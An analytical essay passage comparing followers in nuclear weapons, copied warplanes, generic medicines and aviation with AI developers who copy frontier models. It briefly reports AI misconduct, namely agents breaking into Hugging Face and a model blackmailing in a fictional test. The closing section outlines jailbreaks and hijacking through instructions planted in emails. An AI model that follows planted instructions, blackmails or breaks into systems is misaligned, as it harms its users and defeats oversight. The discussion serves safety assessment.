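The public record shows no criticality accident in a processing plant in any country since the one in Japan. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (American Nuclear Society, 2020) attributes this to shared standards, better equipment, closer oversight and the exchange of lessons between plants. Both originators and followers became safer once they could read about each other's accidents.

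### Copied warplanes

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan and its territories. The Soviet Union kept them, and Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its pieces. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947.

Even an exact copy required judgement. The Americans had specified aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres, so the engineers had to decide where a slightly thicker sheet would make the aircraft too heavy and where a thinner one would make it too weak. They also used Soviet engines and guns. They could do this quickly because the Soviet Union already had an experienced aircraft industry.

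Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that copying of this kind has become much harder because weapons have grown so complex that a follower needs a much more capable industry to reproduce them. They think this outweighs the help followers get from globalisation, modern communications and spying.

Their main example is stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, and *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives more detail. In 1962, a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. Russia and China examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that Serbia shot down in the 1990s, and China has spied on American stealth programmes since the 2000s. Yet by 2019 no other country had a fighter equal to the American F-22, which had entered service 14 years earlier. Tiny defects,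 such as a couple of badly tightened fasteners, can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

China's carrier-based J-15 fighter shows how an incomplete copy can be dangerous. Chinese engineers developed it from a prototype of Russia's Su-33 that China had bought from Ukraine. The J-15's engines were so weak that it could take off from a carrier's short ramp only with half its fuel or half its missiles. Gilli and Gilli blame its flight control software for several fatal accidents. The engineers could not measure the prototype, as they did for its wings, to learn how the software should respond when something went wrong in flight.

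The article provoked a debate, part of which appears in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Another critic, Robert Farley, objected that although China trailed the United States in stealth, it was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little in combat, because an aircraft that is slightly easier to detect can lose to one that is slightly harder to detect. This is a fair answer about fighters, but it applies less well to AI, because a model six months behind the best can still be useful to a buyer or dangerous in the hands of an attacker.

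China has made a good deal of progress since 2019. Its J-20 stealth fighters now fly with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. In November 2025 its navy commissioned the carrier *Fujian*, whose electromagnetic catapults mean a J-15 no longer has to take off with only half its load. Before that, only the United States had a carrier with such catapults. Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not catch up quickly by copying, but it has since narrowed the gap they described through years of its own engineering. It is harder to establish whether China's aircraft have become safer, because the country doesn't publish full accident figures.

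### How well the comparison fits AI

Software removes many of the difficulties that slowed the weapon makers. Copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas two bombs built to the same plans can differ because a supplier changed a material or a worker held a part differently. A follower that downloads the weights has no castings to perfect, so the four years the Soviet Union needed are a poor guide to how long it will take. That timeline is a better guide for a developer working from a published recipe, which has to collect the data and get the training to work, as Khariton's team had to make the explosives.

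Copying a model does not copy the conditions in which the originator used it. Suppose an originator runs a model behind a filter, and its staff review suspicious conversations every morning. A hospital group then downloads the weights, connects the model to its prescription system and assigns nobody to review anything. The model is the same, but the hospital group has changed what can go wrong, as the workers in Tokaimura did when they poured a familiar solution into a different tank.

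An AI follower can test its product much more cheaply than a bomb maker could. It can run thousands of trials a day, and a failed trial in a properly isolated system hurts nobody. A follower that wants to understand its safeguards should therefore be able to learn faster than Mayak did. But it may have less reason to try, because the radiation at Mayak injured the plant's own workers, while the victims of a misused model may have no connection to the company that made it.

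Followers also learn from seeing that something can be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the British test of 1952 encouraged France by suggesting that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build a bomb. A new AI model encourages rivals in the same way. But they can't tell from its release how many dangerous faults the originator fixed beforehand, and if the launch causes no trouble, they may conclude there were none.

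An assessor can look for a change like Penney's by asking the follower what it has altered in the originator's design or procedures because it thought the original was unsafe for its own users. If it made such a change, its engineers should be able to describe the accident they were worried about and how much speed or capability they gave up. If it didn't, the assessor can pick one precaution the follower copied and ask what would happen if a customer removed it.

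## Compare with generic medicines

Makers of generic medicines copy openly, unlike the Soviet bomb makers, who copied in secret with no outsider checking whether their copy was as safe as the original. The law sets out what generic makers may take from the originator and what they must prove themselves. By 2008, generics accounted for 69% of American prescriptions and 16% of prescription spending, according to *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), a study by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

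### What the law lets a follower skip

A company that invents a drug has to show in trials on patients that the drug is safe and works. Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy a recent drug generally had to repeat those trials or find published ones. That year Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, which lets the copier file a shorter application. The FDA relies on what it concluded from the originator's trials. The generic maker doesn't need to see the trial data, much of which the FDA keeps confidential.

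In return, the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938, as amended) requires the copy to have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and to be given by the same route. The label must also be the same, apart from details such as the manufacturer's name, and the copy must be bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers about the same amount of the drug to the blood at about the same rate. The FDA can refuse approval if the factory's methods are inadequate, and can withdraw it if the company repeatedly fails to keep records or file required reports, including those on side effects.

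The Act also forbids the FDA from asking for anything beyond the items listed in the Act. A generic maker has to understand its own manufacturing, but it never has to explain why the maximum dose is what it is or what went wrong in the originator's early trials. Congress instead requires it to show that its drug is the same as the originator's.

The same-label rule gives generic makers little reason to look for new dangers. A generic maker that finds one can tell the FDA but can't add a stronger warning on its own. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* that patients therefore couldn't sue generic makers under state law for inadequate warnings. The arrangement works only if the originator or the FDA keeps studying the drug.

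### How the bioequivalence test works

The test assumes that a drug's effects depend on how much of it reaches the blood and how fast. If two tablets produce the same concentrations over time, they should help and harm patients equally.

In a typical study, 24 to 36 healthy volunteers take a single dose of the brand-name drug on one occasion and of the generic on another, in random order. Researchers take repeated blood samples to work out the peak concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration against time. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of generic to brand, with a 90% confidence interval to allow for chance. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so that neither product may deliver more than 20% less than the other.

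For a simple study of this kind, the interval is:

$$\exp\left(\bar{d} \pm t \, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the logarithms of the generic and brand readings, and $n$ is the number of volunteers. The value $s$ measures how much one person's readings vary between occasions, also on the logarithmic scale. The value $t$ comes from statistical tables and is 1.717 for 24 volunteers. The table gives three invented results for peak concentration, each from 24 volunteers.

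| Average ratio | Variation ($s$) | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20 | 86.0% to 104.9% | Pass |
| 87% | 0.20 | 78.8% to 96.1% | Fail |
| 95% | 0.45 | 76.0% to 118.7% | Fail |

In the first case, $\bar{d}$ is log 0.95, or −0.051, and the margin on either side is 1.717 × 0.20 × √(2/24), or 0.099. The interval therefore runs from −0.150 to 0.048, or from 86.0% to 104.9% when converted back from logarithms.

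The second product fails although it is only 13% below the brand, so it is wrong to say that the FDA lets generics be 20% weaker. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that products more than 12–13% apart are unlikely to pass. The third product is as close to the brand as the first but fails because its readings vary too much to rule out a larger difference. With 40 volunteers and the same average and variation, it would narrowly pass.

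When a generic passes a test of equivalence to the brand-name drug, the result applies to the conditions of that test. One company's liquid version of cyclosporine, which stops patients rejecting transplanted organs, matched the brand when people drank it in water but not in apple juice. The company's own study revealed the difference.

For years, generic makers could also leave failed studies out of their applications. Since July 2009 they have had to submit every bioequivalence study of the formulation they want to sell. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) adds that they should explain any failure.

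### How well generics have performed

In 2008 Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 47 studies that compared generic and brand-name drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, 38 of them randomised trials. Generics and brands had equivalent clinical effects in all seven trials of beta-blockers, ten of eleven trials of diuretics and five of seven trials of calcium channel blockers. They were also equivalent in all five trials of warfarin, a blood thinner for which a small error in dose can be dangerous. The reviewers found no sign that the brands were better in the results they could combine, but these covered only 837 people, too few to reveal a rare harm.

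Davit and colleagues examined 2,070 bioequivalence studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, generic and brand differed by 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total exposure. In nearly 98% of the studies, total exposure differed by less than 10%. Approved copies were thus usually much closer to the original than the FDA's bioequivalence limits might suggest. The analysis included only studies that had passed, so it can't show how often generic makers fail. It also included few volunteers over 60.

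More recent evidence covers many more patients. *Can Generic Medications Be a Safe and Effective Alternative to Brand-Name Drugs* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 studies with 384,640 participants and found almost the same risk of heart attack, stroke and similar events with generics as with brands (risk ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15). Statins were an exception, with a risk ratio of 1.13. Drug companies funded 41 of the 87 studies in the full review, though the results didn't differ significantly by funding source.

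The least favourable result for generics comes from a 2025 study by Noh, Gray and colleagues, which compared generics made in different countries. It covered 1,284 drugs made in emerging economies, 93% of them in India, and 1,159 equivalents made in advanced economies, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The researchers used drug labels to trace each product to its factory and counted reports of death, disability, hospitalisation and other severe outcomes in the FDA's database of side effects. Indian generics had 54% more of these reports than matched American ones, after adjustment for sales volume and other factors, according to a release from Kelley School of Business. The difference came from older drugs, whose prices competition has pushed lowest.

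Ball, one of the researchers, told senators that manufacturing was the most reasonable explanation for the difference (*Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, 2025). Ball treats the matched drugs' designs as equivalent because they had the same active ingredient, form and route into the body. Buyers can't see the quality of a generic, so they choose on price, which gives factories a reason to save money at the expense of quality.

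The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, rejected the study. It objected that the database can contain several reports of one event, doesn't record how many people took each drug, and can't prove that a drug caused the harm, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics*. Dinesh Thakur, a public health activist, replied that the FDA uses the same reports when it decides on recalls. Ball argues that errors in the data should be random and so should not produce a difference between countries.

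That last argument is the weakest part of the defence, because companies and doctors in different supply chains may have different reporting habits. *An Algorithm to Identify Generic Drugs* (2017) also reported that no reliable method existed for identifying generics in the database. The adjustment for sales volume partly addresses the complaint about missing patient numbers. But a side-effect report, unlike a public report on an air accident, seldom establishes a cause. The study also compares two groups of followers under the same law. If its finding is right, the Indian factories had as much access to the originators' evidence as the American ones but differed in how carefully they did the work.

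### Valsartan: a changed process

Valsartan is a blood-pressure drug. In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai, which supplied the active ingredient to makers of generic tablets, approved a new process that used a different solvent to increase yield and lower cost. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine. The factory also used nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and dimethylamine can react with nitrite to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen.

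Nobody noticed the NDMA until June 2018, when a customer complained about an unexplained peak in a chemical test. Regulators around the world then recalled valsartan. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reports that the recall later extended to two related drugs from at least ten companies. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected valsartan every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer.

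A bioequivalence study could not have found this fault, because it measures the active ingredient, not impurities such as NDMA. The originator's trials could not have found it either, because their patients took valsartan made by a different process.

Huahai argued that predicting the reaction would have taken "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA disagreed in its warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), saying the company should have considered what the solvent might turn into. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* reports that FDA leaders had earlier said the opposite. Other firms' valsartan also contained NDMA, though at much lower levels.

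The failure began with a gap in Huahai's knowledge that regulators and competitors largely shared. Weak testing then let the failure continue for years. Huahai's staff had seen a peak near where NDMA would appear and dismissed it as noise, and the FDA found an unidentified peak in the same area in test results from 2012. When the company finally investigated, it concluded that only one of its processes was at fault, but the FDA found NDMA in batches from another process that did not use the solvent.

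### Budeprion XL: an untested dose

Budeprion XL, made by Impax and sold by Teva, was a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Both tablets released the same ingredient, bupropion, over many hours. Wellbutrin XL had a coating that controlled how fast the drug escaped, while Budeprion XL held the drug in a material that released it gradually.

When the FDA approved the generic in December 2006, it had bioequivalence results for the 150 mg tablet only. High doses of bupropion can cause seizures, so the agency did not ask for a study of the 300 mg tablet in healthy volunteers and assumed it would behave like the smaller one. Patients who switched to the generic soon reported that their depression had returned or that they had new side effects. The FDA reviewed the complaints in 2008 and upheld its approval.

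The FDA later paid for its own study of the 300 mg tablet in 24 volunteers. The generic's peak concentration was about 75% of the brand's, and its total exposure about 86%. An average of 75% fails however small the variation, because the confidence interval around it must extend below the 80% limit. The FDA announced the result in October 2012, and the companies stopped selling the tablet. One of the four other generic versions failed a similar study the next year.

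The testing was weak, and the regulator shared the blame because it had accepted the shortcut. The test itself worked once somebody ran it on the right tablet. The delay was partly due to who had to investigate. The FDA has written that, for reported generic failures in general, it lacks the resources to run independent clinical studies and the authority to make the industry run them.

Budeprion also weakens Ball's reasoning about Indian factories. It had the same active ingredient, form and route as Wellbutrin XL but a different design, so manufacturing isn't the only likely explanation for a difference between drugs that match on those three features.

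### Ranbaxy: invented results

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug makers. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements. Thakur was the whistleblower who exposed Ranbaxy's practices (Counterview, 2025).

Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf. A company is supposed to store samples at a set temperature and test them at intervals of several months. Ranbaxy tested some samples on the same day, or within a few days of each other, but reported dates months apart. It also kept some of them in a refrigerator, where drugs usually last longer.

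The cause was dishonesty. The staff knew which dates and temperatures to write down, so they knew what the test required, and more training would not have helped. Checking the paperwork more carefully would have helped only a little, because it looked correct.

Surprise inspections offer better protection than announced ones. The FDA has usually given factories in India and China weeks or months of notice, but American ones little or none. Ball described a working paper on a trial of unannounced inspections in India. Plants' odds of receiving the worst rating were nearly 250% higher when inspectors arrived unannounced than when the same plants had been warned.

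### Eprex: an originator's mistake

Eprex was a brand of epoetin, a protein that makes the body produce red blood cells. Amgen developed the drug, and Johnson & Johnson sold it in Europe under licence for patients with kidney disease. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson replaced the human albumin that kept the drug stable with polysorbate 80, a common additive. European regulators had worried that albumin, a blood protein, might transmit the human form of mad cow disease.

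Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and the body's own version of the protein. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, and they needed transfusions. Between January 1998 and April 2004, doctors reported 175 such cases with Eprex and 11 with a rival brand.

Johnson & Johnson's main explanation was that polysorbate 80 drew substances out of the rubber stoppers in its syringes and that these substances provoked the immune system. Other scientists suspected clumps of protein or poor refrigeration. The company coated the stoppers, and doctors began to inject the drug into a vein instead of under the skin. Cases fell sharply, but because several things changed at once, it was hard to tell which change had worked.

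The company had sold epoetin for about ten years and made the change to protect patients, yet it did not know everything the albumin had been doing. A follower given the company's complete written file would not have found that information in it.

### What AI would need

Generic drug makers have largely matched the originators' safety record without inheriting much of their understanding. This worked because a regulator held the originators' evidence, let generic makers rely on it, and checked that their products were the same. AI has no such arrangement, and two parts of it would be hard to set up.

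Generic medicines can be tested for sameness by comparing blood levels, because both tablets contain the same molecule and a well-supported theory relates its concentration to its effects. No similar theory connects a model's answers on one set of questions to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose that an originator's model complies with 5.0% of harmful requests and a follower's with 5.2%. The ratio is 104%, well within the limits for a drug, but the originator's model may comply with requests about picking locks and the follower's with requests about nerve agents. Tang and Yen's student models, described earlier, showed no consistent difference in refusals even though their teachers had taught them opposite attitudes to harming people.

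A generic tablet's formula also stays the same until the manufacturer changes it, and the FDA can then ask for new bioequivalence evidence. Valsartan and Eprex both developed safety problems after a change that somebody thought was an improvement. AI developers update models every few months, and customers retrain them, connect them to new tools or rewrite their instructions.

AI originators' safety evidence is also less suitable for followers to rely on than drug originators' evidence. A drug company's trials follow standards that the regulator sets and reviews, while AI companies largely choose their own safety tests. A regulator that let followers rely on those tests would first have to decide whether the tests were good enough for the originator's own system.

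AI comes closest to generic medicine when a company runs another developer's released weights without altering them. Engineers can confirm that the two files are identical, which is a stricter check than the blood tests used to compare a generic with the original drug. The originator's results for the bare model then apply to the copy if the settings and instructions match, but results that depended on the originator's filters or monitoring don't. For a distilled or retrained model, an assessor can still borrow some of the FDA's rules by asking the developer for every safety test it ran, including the failures and the reasons for them, and a list of changes since the last test.

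Followers may not want a stricter system, even if someone designs one. A generic maker profits from proving that its product is the same as the original, because the proof saves it the cost of new trials. An AI follower usually wants to sell a model that is better, cheaper to run or less restricted, and at present it can release that model in most places without proving anything about its safety. It would have reason to accept limits on what it could change only if it otherwise had to produce all the safety evidence itself.

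## Compare with later aircraft makers and airlines

Investigators publish detailed accounts of why aircraft crash, which has given later aircraft makers an advantage that makers of copied bombs and generic medicines mostly lacked. One of the most influential accounts concerns the de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that in May 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers.

### What the Comet inquiry found

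Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing all 56 people on board. After the first crash, near Elba in January, de Havilland modified the fleet to address every cause its engineers could think of, but they overlooked metal fatigue in the cabin, where small cracks grow as the pressure rises and falls on each flight. Flights resumed on 23 March, and the second Comet crashed near Naples 16 days later.

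*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how investigators found the cause of the crashes. They put a Comet's cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of flight. The cabin had already made 1,230 real flights and split at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated ones. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900. Searchers then recovered part of the Elba aircraft's roof, which showed clear signs of fatigue around two small windows for radio equipment.

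The rules required de Havilland to test the Comet's cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, but the company tested it at twice the working pressure. According to the British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both de Havilland and the body that certified its aircraft believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953 the company also put a test cabin through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, and the Comet's planned life was 10,000 flights.

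De Havilland ran the fatigue test on a cabin it had already overpressurised. The overload had permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in any Comet that carried passengers. Anthropic's blackmail test became misleading in a similar way once the company had trained a model on situations like those in the test.

### What rivals took from it

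The best-documented result is a British rule of July 1956, which required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. The influence on American rivals is harder to establish, and there are reasons to doubt the popular story that Boeing and Douglas learned from the Comet to round off their windows. Boeing committed itself to a jet prototype in 1952 and flew it in July 1954, more than six months before the inquiry reported. Douglas announced its DC-8 in June 1955, when its engineers could have read the report, but still gave it large, roughly rectangular windows with rounded corners.

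A more important difference between the Comet and Boeing's 707 was how their designers guarded against structural failure. De Havilland had estimated how long each critical part would last and planned to repair or replace it by then. Boeing designed the 707 so that other parts would carry the load if one failed and the structure would stop a spreading crack. The FAA describes this as a difference in design philosophy, not as something Boeing took from the inquiry. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled people from the American companies admitting that the accidents could have happened to them. If so, they gained a warning to take cabin fatigue seriously, which is more useful than knowing what shape to make a window.

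Boeing's approach also had a gap. In 1977, part of an ageing 707's tail broke off from fatigue as the aircraft was landing in Zambia. Today's rules combine the two philosophies and require an aircraft to stay safe with a certain amount of damage until the next inspection.

### How aviation spreads its lessons

The British government held the Comet hearings in public, with representatives of Italy and South Africa present, and sold the report for eight shillings. The inquiry blamed nobody and recorded that de Havilland had given every assistance, although the findings were bound to help its competitors. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, covered the Elba crash in an accident digest, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* lists among its sources. Government engineers were still publishing new tests years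 later. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) described experiments on another Comet cabin.

Most countries now investigate crashes under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators are supposed to publish a final report, within a year if possible, which competitors can read to learn what failed and why.

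Regulators turn safety lessons into legal requirements, so they don't rely on competitors to read about them. If a type of aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault, regulators issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires everyone who operates that type to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it. Before a new type can enter service, its maker also needs a type certificate, for which it must show that the design meets rules that often came from past accidents. A company that had never heard of the Comet would still have to run its fatigue test on a fresh cabin, which would protect its passengers even if the company didn't know the reason for the rule.

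The system depends on governments following it. In March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed, killing everyone on board. More than three years later, China had still not published a final report.

### Makers with different access

The makers of the Soviet Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, had the least access to this system. The aircraft resembled the Anglo-French Concorde, and in 1965 French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline Aeroflot's Paris office on suspicion of collecting Concorde's secrets. The Tu-144 flew before Concorde, in December 1968, but one crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973 and killed 14 people. The official inquiry never settled the cause, so other makers could learn little from the crash. Aeroflot stopped carrying passengers on the Tu-144 in 1978 after 55 passenger flights, far too few to calculate an accident rate.

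Airbus, founded in 1970, was a new company with experienced people. Hawker Siddeley, which had taken over de Havilland, designed the wing of Airbus's first airliner. In Boeing's own accident statistics, the Airbus A320 family and the generation of 737s before the MAX now have similar rates, at around one fatal crash per ten million departures. The A320 was the first airliner to have digital controls between the pilot and the wings, and this contributed to its early trouble. Three crashed in its first four years of service. In two of those crashes, investigators suspected that the pilots had selected the wrong automatic mode, a hazard Airbus could not have read about in anyone else's accident reports.

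Embraer, in Brazil, built American and Italian aircraft under licence before it won foreign certification for its own small propeller airliner in the late 1970s. It has built more than 1,600 of its E-Jets, which entered service in 2004. By the end of 2024, three had been in fatal crashes, none of which began with a design fault. One crashed through pilot error, one because the captain deliberately flew it into the ground, and one after Russian air defences hit it.

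Russia's Sukhoi Superjet had also had three fatal crashes by then, from a fleet of about 200. That is a worse record, but the numbers are too small to compare with confidence, and two of the crashes were outside normal passenger service (a demonstration flight that hit a mountain and a flight without passengers after maintenance). Sukhoi had Boeing as a consultant and won European certification in 2012. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European regulator suspended the certificate, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines. A follower can therefore lose access to safety knowledge for reasons unrelated to safety.

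China's state-owned COMAC had plenty of foreign technology. Its first jet, the ARJ21 (now the C909), uses American engines and has the same fuselage cross-section as the American MD-80, which Chinese workers had assembled under licence. A state-owned consortium started the project in 2002, planning to fly the jet in 2005 and put it into service 18 months later. The consortium became part of the newly formed COMAC in 2008. The ARJ21 first flew that year and carried its first paying passengers in 2016. Its flight tests took about 5,000 hours, compared with roughly 3,000 for a typical Airbus or Boeing of similar layout. COMAC and China's regulator were both learning as they went, because neither had taken a modern jet airliner through full certification before.

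The larger C919 also ran late. Airbus flew the A350 for the second time five days after its first flight, but COMAC waited nearly five months between the C919's first two flights in 2017 because it had started flying the aircraft before some of the ground tests and instruments were ready. Reuters reported in 2020 that COMAC engineers had miscalculated the forces on the engines in flight and sent the wrong figures to the engines' manufacturer. COMAC had these problems despite spying that prosecutors linked to the C919. In 2022, an American court sentenced a Chinese intelligence officer to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets.

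Neither aircraft had a fatal crash in its first years of service, which is encouraging, but such a short record is weak evidence of safety. If each flight has a probability $p$ of a fatal crash, the chance of no crashes in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A type that has made 300,000 flights without a fatal crash could therefore still have a true rate of one fatal crash per 100,000 flights, about a hundred times the A320's rate. The same arithmetic applies to a new AI model with no reported incidents, except that some incidents may have happened without its developer knowing.

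### The same aircraft in different hands

Most airlines buy from the same few manufacturers, so comparing them shows how much depends on whoever uses the product. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2006), in *World Airline Safety*, measured the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will not survive it:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of flights and $x_i$ is the share of passengers killed on flight $i$, which is almost always 0. If one crash kills all its passengers and another kills half, the sum is 1.5. With 12 million flights, the risk would be one in 8 million. The measure ignores distance because most crashes happen near take-off or landing.

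The table gives this risk for three groups of countries. The figures for 2000–07 come from INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), those for 2008–12 from Barnett's *Moving Up* (2013), and those for 2008–17 from Barnett's *Airline Safety* (2019). The middle group includes Brazil, India and, in these years, China.

| Period | Richest countries | Advancing countries | Least developed countries |
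|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–07 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–12 | about 1 in 20 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 21.6 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 800,000 |

The advancing countries caught up faster than Barnett had expected. In 2010 he tentatively suggested that their airlines lagged because their cultures had not changed along with their economies, for instance in how readily people challenge authority. Three years later he warned against such explanations, because those airlines had nearly closed the gap. South Korean airlines, a common example of the cultural problem, had no passenger deaths from 2008 to 2012. Such a quick reversal is a reason to be cautious about attributing an AI developer's weak safety record to its national culture.

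Barnett later came to prefer the risk per boarding (passengers killed divided by passengers carried), because the aircraft that crashed were smaller than average. On that measure, China's risk for 2008–17 was one in 79.6 million, lower than that of the richest countries as a group. In his latest figures, reported in MIT News' *Study*, the worldwide risk for 2018–22 was one in 13.7 million boardings. In the two safest groups of countries, which now include China, it was about one in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was roughly one in 2.2 million, 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

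Part of that difference may come from where airlines fly. Barnett found that the risk of death per flight in 2000–05 was one in 13 million on airlines from rich countries and one in 1.5 million on airlines from developing countries. But on routes between the two groups of countries, where both kinds of airline compete, the risk was one in 1.5 million for each. Airlines on the same route share the same airports, air traffic control, terrain and weather. The developing countries' airlines on these routes may also have been their best ones. The evidence is thin, since his figures imply the equivalent of only four or five crashes with no survivors on these routes in six years, but it is still a reason to examine where a product will be used before blaming the company that supplies or runs it.

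### Learning from other people's accidents

Publishing an accident report doesn't guarantee that other companies will act on it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made a change to the aircraft's water deflectors that British Airways had recommended in 1995. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) uses this example to introduce a study of why some airlines learn more than others.

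They collected 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then calculated how varied each airline's recent causes had been:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{23} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the proportion of causes in category $i$. If all the causes fall into one category, $H$ is 0, and if they are spread evenly across four, it is about 1.39.

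Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. One executive gave an example of why this might be. A pilot at the executive's airline had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and in a separate accident mechanics had forgotten to replace engine covers. Because the accidents looked different, the airline looked for what they had in common and found that it had been pressing everyone to leave on time.

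Varied causes mainly benefited airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Only airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex airlines may have better access to industry information and departments to analyse it, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity. But they measured industry experience in miles flown, not in other airlines' accidents, so better technology and stricter regulation could explain the improvement just as well.

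Stronger evidence comes from companies and agencies that launch satellites. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, found that they learned more from failures, including those of other organisations, than from successes. An AI follower that sees only an originator's successful releases may therefore learn little about safety from them.

### An originator that lost its understanding

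Boeing shows that a company's own experience can fade. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responding to a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A related system that Boeing had earlier designed for a military tanker compared two sensors. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. China's regulator grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

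### Which conditions hold for AI

Airbus and Embraer became about as safe as the pioneers with the help of published accident reports and people who had built aircraft before. They had a strong commercial reason to use that knowledge, because they could not sell to airlines in America or Europe without certification. Airlines faced similar pressure. Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator does not, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from adding American routes.

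COMAC's inexperience caused years of delay but, as far as the public record shows, no passenger deaths. To get its aircraft certified, the company had to find many of its mistakes before passengers flew on them. AI developers rarely face such a test, so an inexperienced developer's customers may be the first to find its mistakes.

AI has some of aviation's other advantages. Experienced engineers move between companies, and outsiders sometimes investigate failures, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But no treaty like the Chicago Convention requires a developer to admit investigators or let competitors read the findings. The European Union and California require developers to report some serious incidents to officials, but these reports are less useful to a follower than a full public account of the causes would be.

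Aviation's lessons also last longer. The 1956 rule about testing a fresh cabin still makes sense for a metal airliner, but a precaution that worked on one AI model may fail on its successor a few months later.

An assessor can ask the follower which incident at another company last led it to change its model or procedures, and what it changed. A large developer should have someone whose job is to study such incidents. A small one may be more like the airlines with simple fleets, which seem to have learned mostly from their own accidents, and it may have had too few incidents of its own so far to learn much.

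## Test the model the follower has released

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, even if its developer refuses to answer questions. Governments, companies and individual researchers have published many tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

### What to test

The simplest test is to send the model openly harmful requests, such as one for ransomware, and count the refusals. A low refusal rate suggests that the developer did little refusal training or that later training undid it. A high rate is less informative, because a model can learn to react to alarming words without recognising unstated harm.

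Testers also need tasks that spread the harm over many steps. An agent building a working exploit may spend hours reading code and fixing errors, and no single step looks worse than ordinary programming.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Testers usually try a few dozen public ones and report the most effective, because a real attacker would use that one. If a well-known jailbreak works on a new model, the developer either didn't try it or didn't fix the problem.

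Hijacking harms the model's own user. An attacker plants an instruction in an email or document, and an agent that reads it follows that instruction instead of the user's. Any company that lets an agent read its mail therefore needs the results of hijacking tests.

The last test looks for misconduct that nobody requested, such as blackmail in a fictional office. It matters most to customers who give an agent passwords or money and leave it to work alone.

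### DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5

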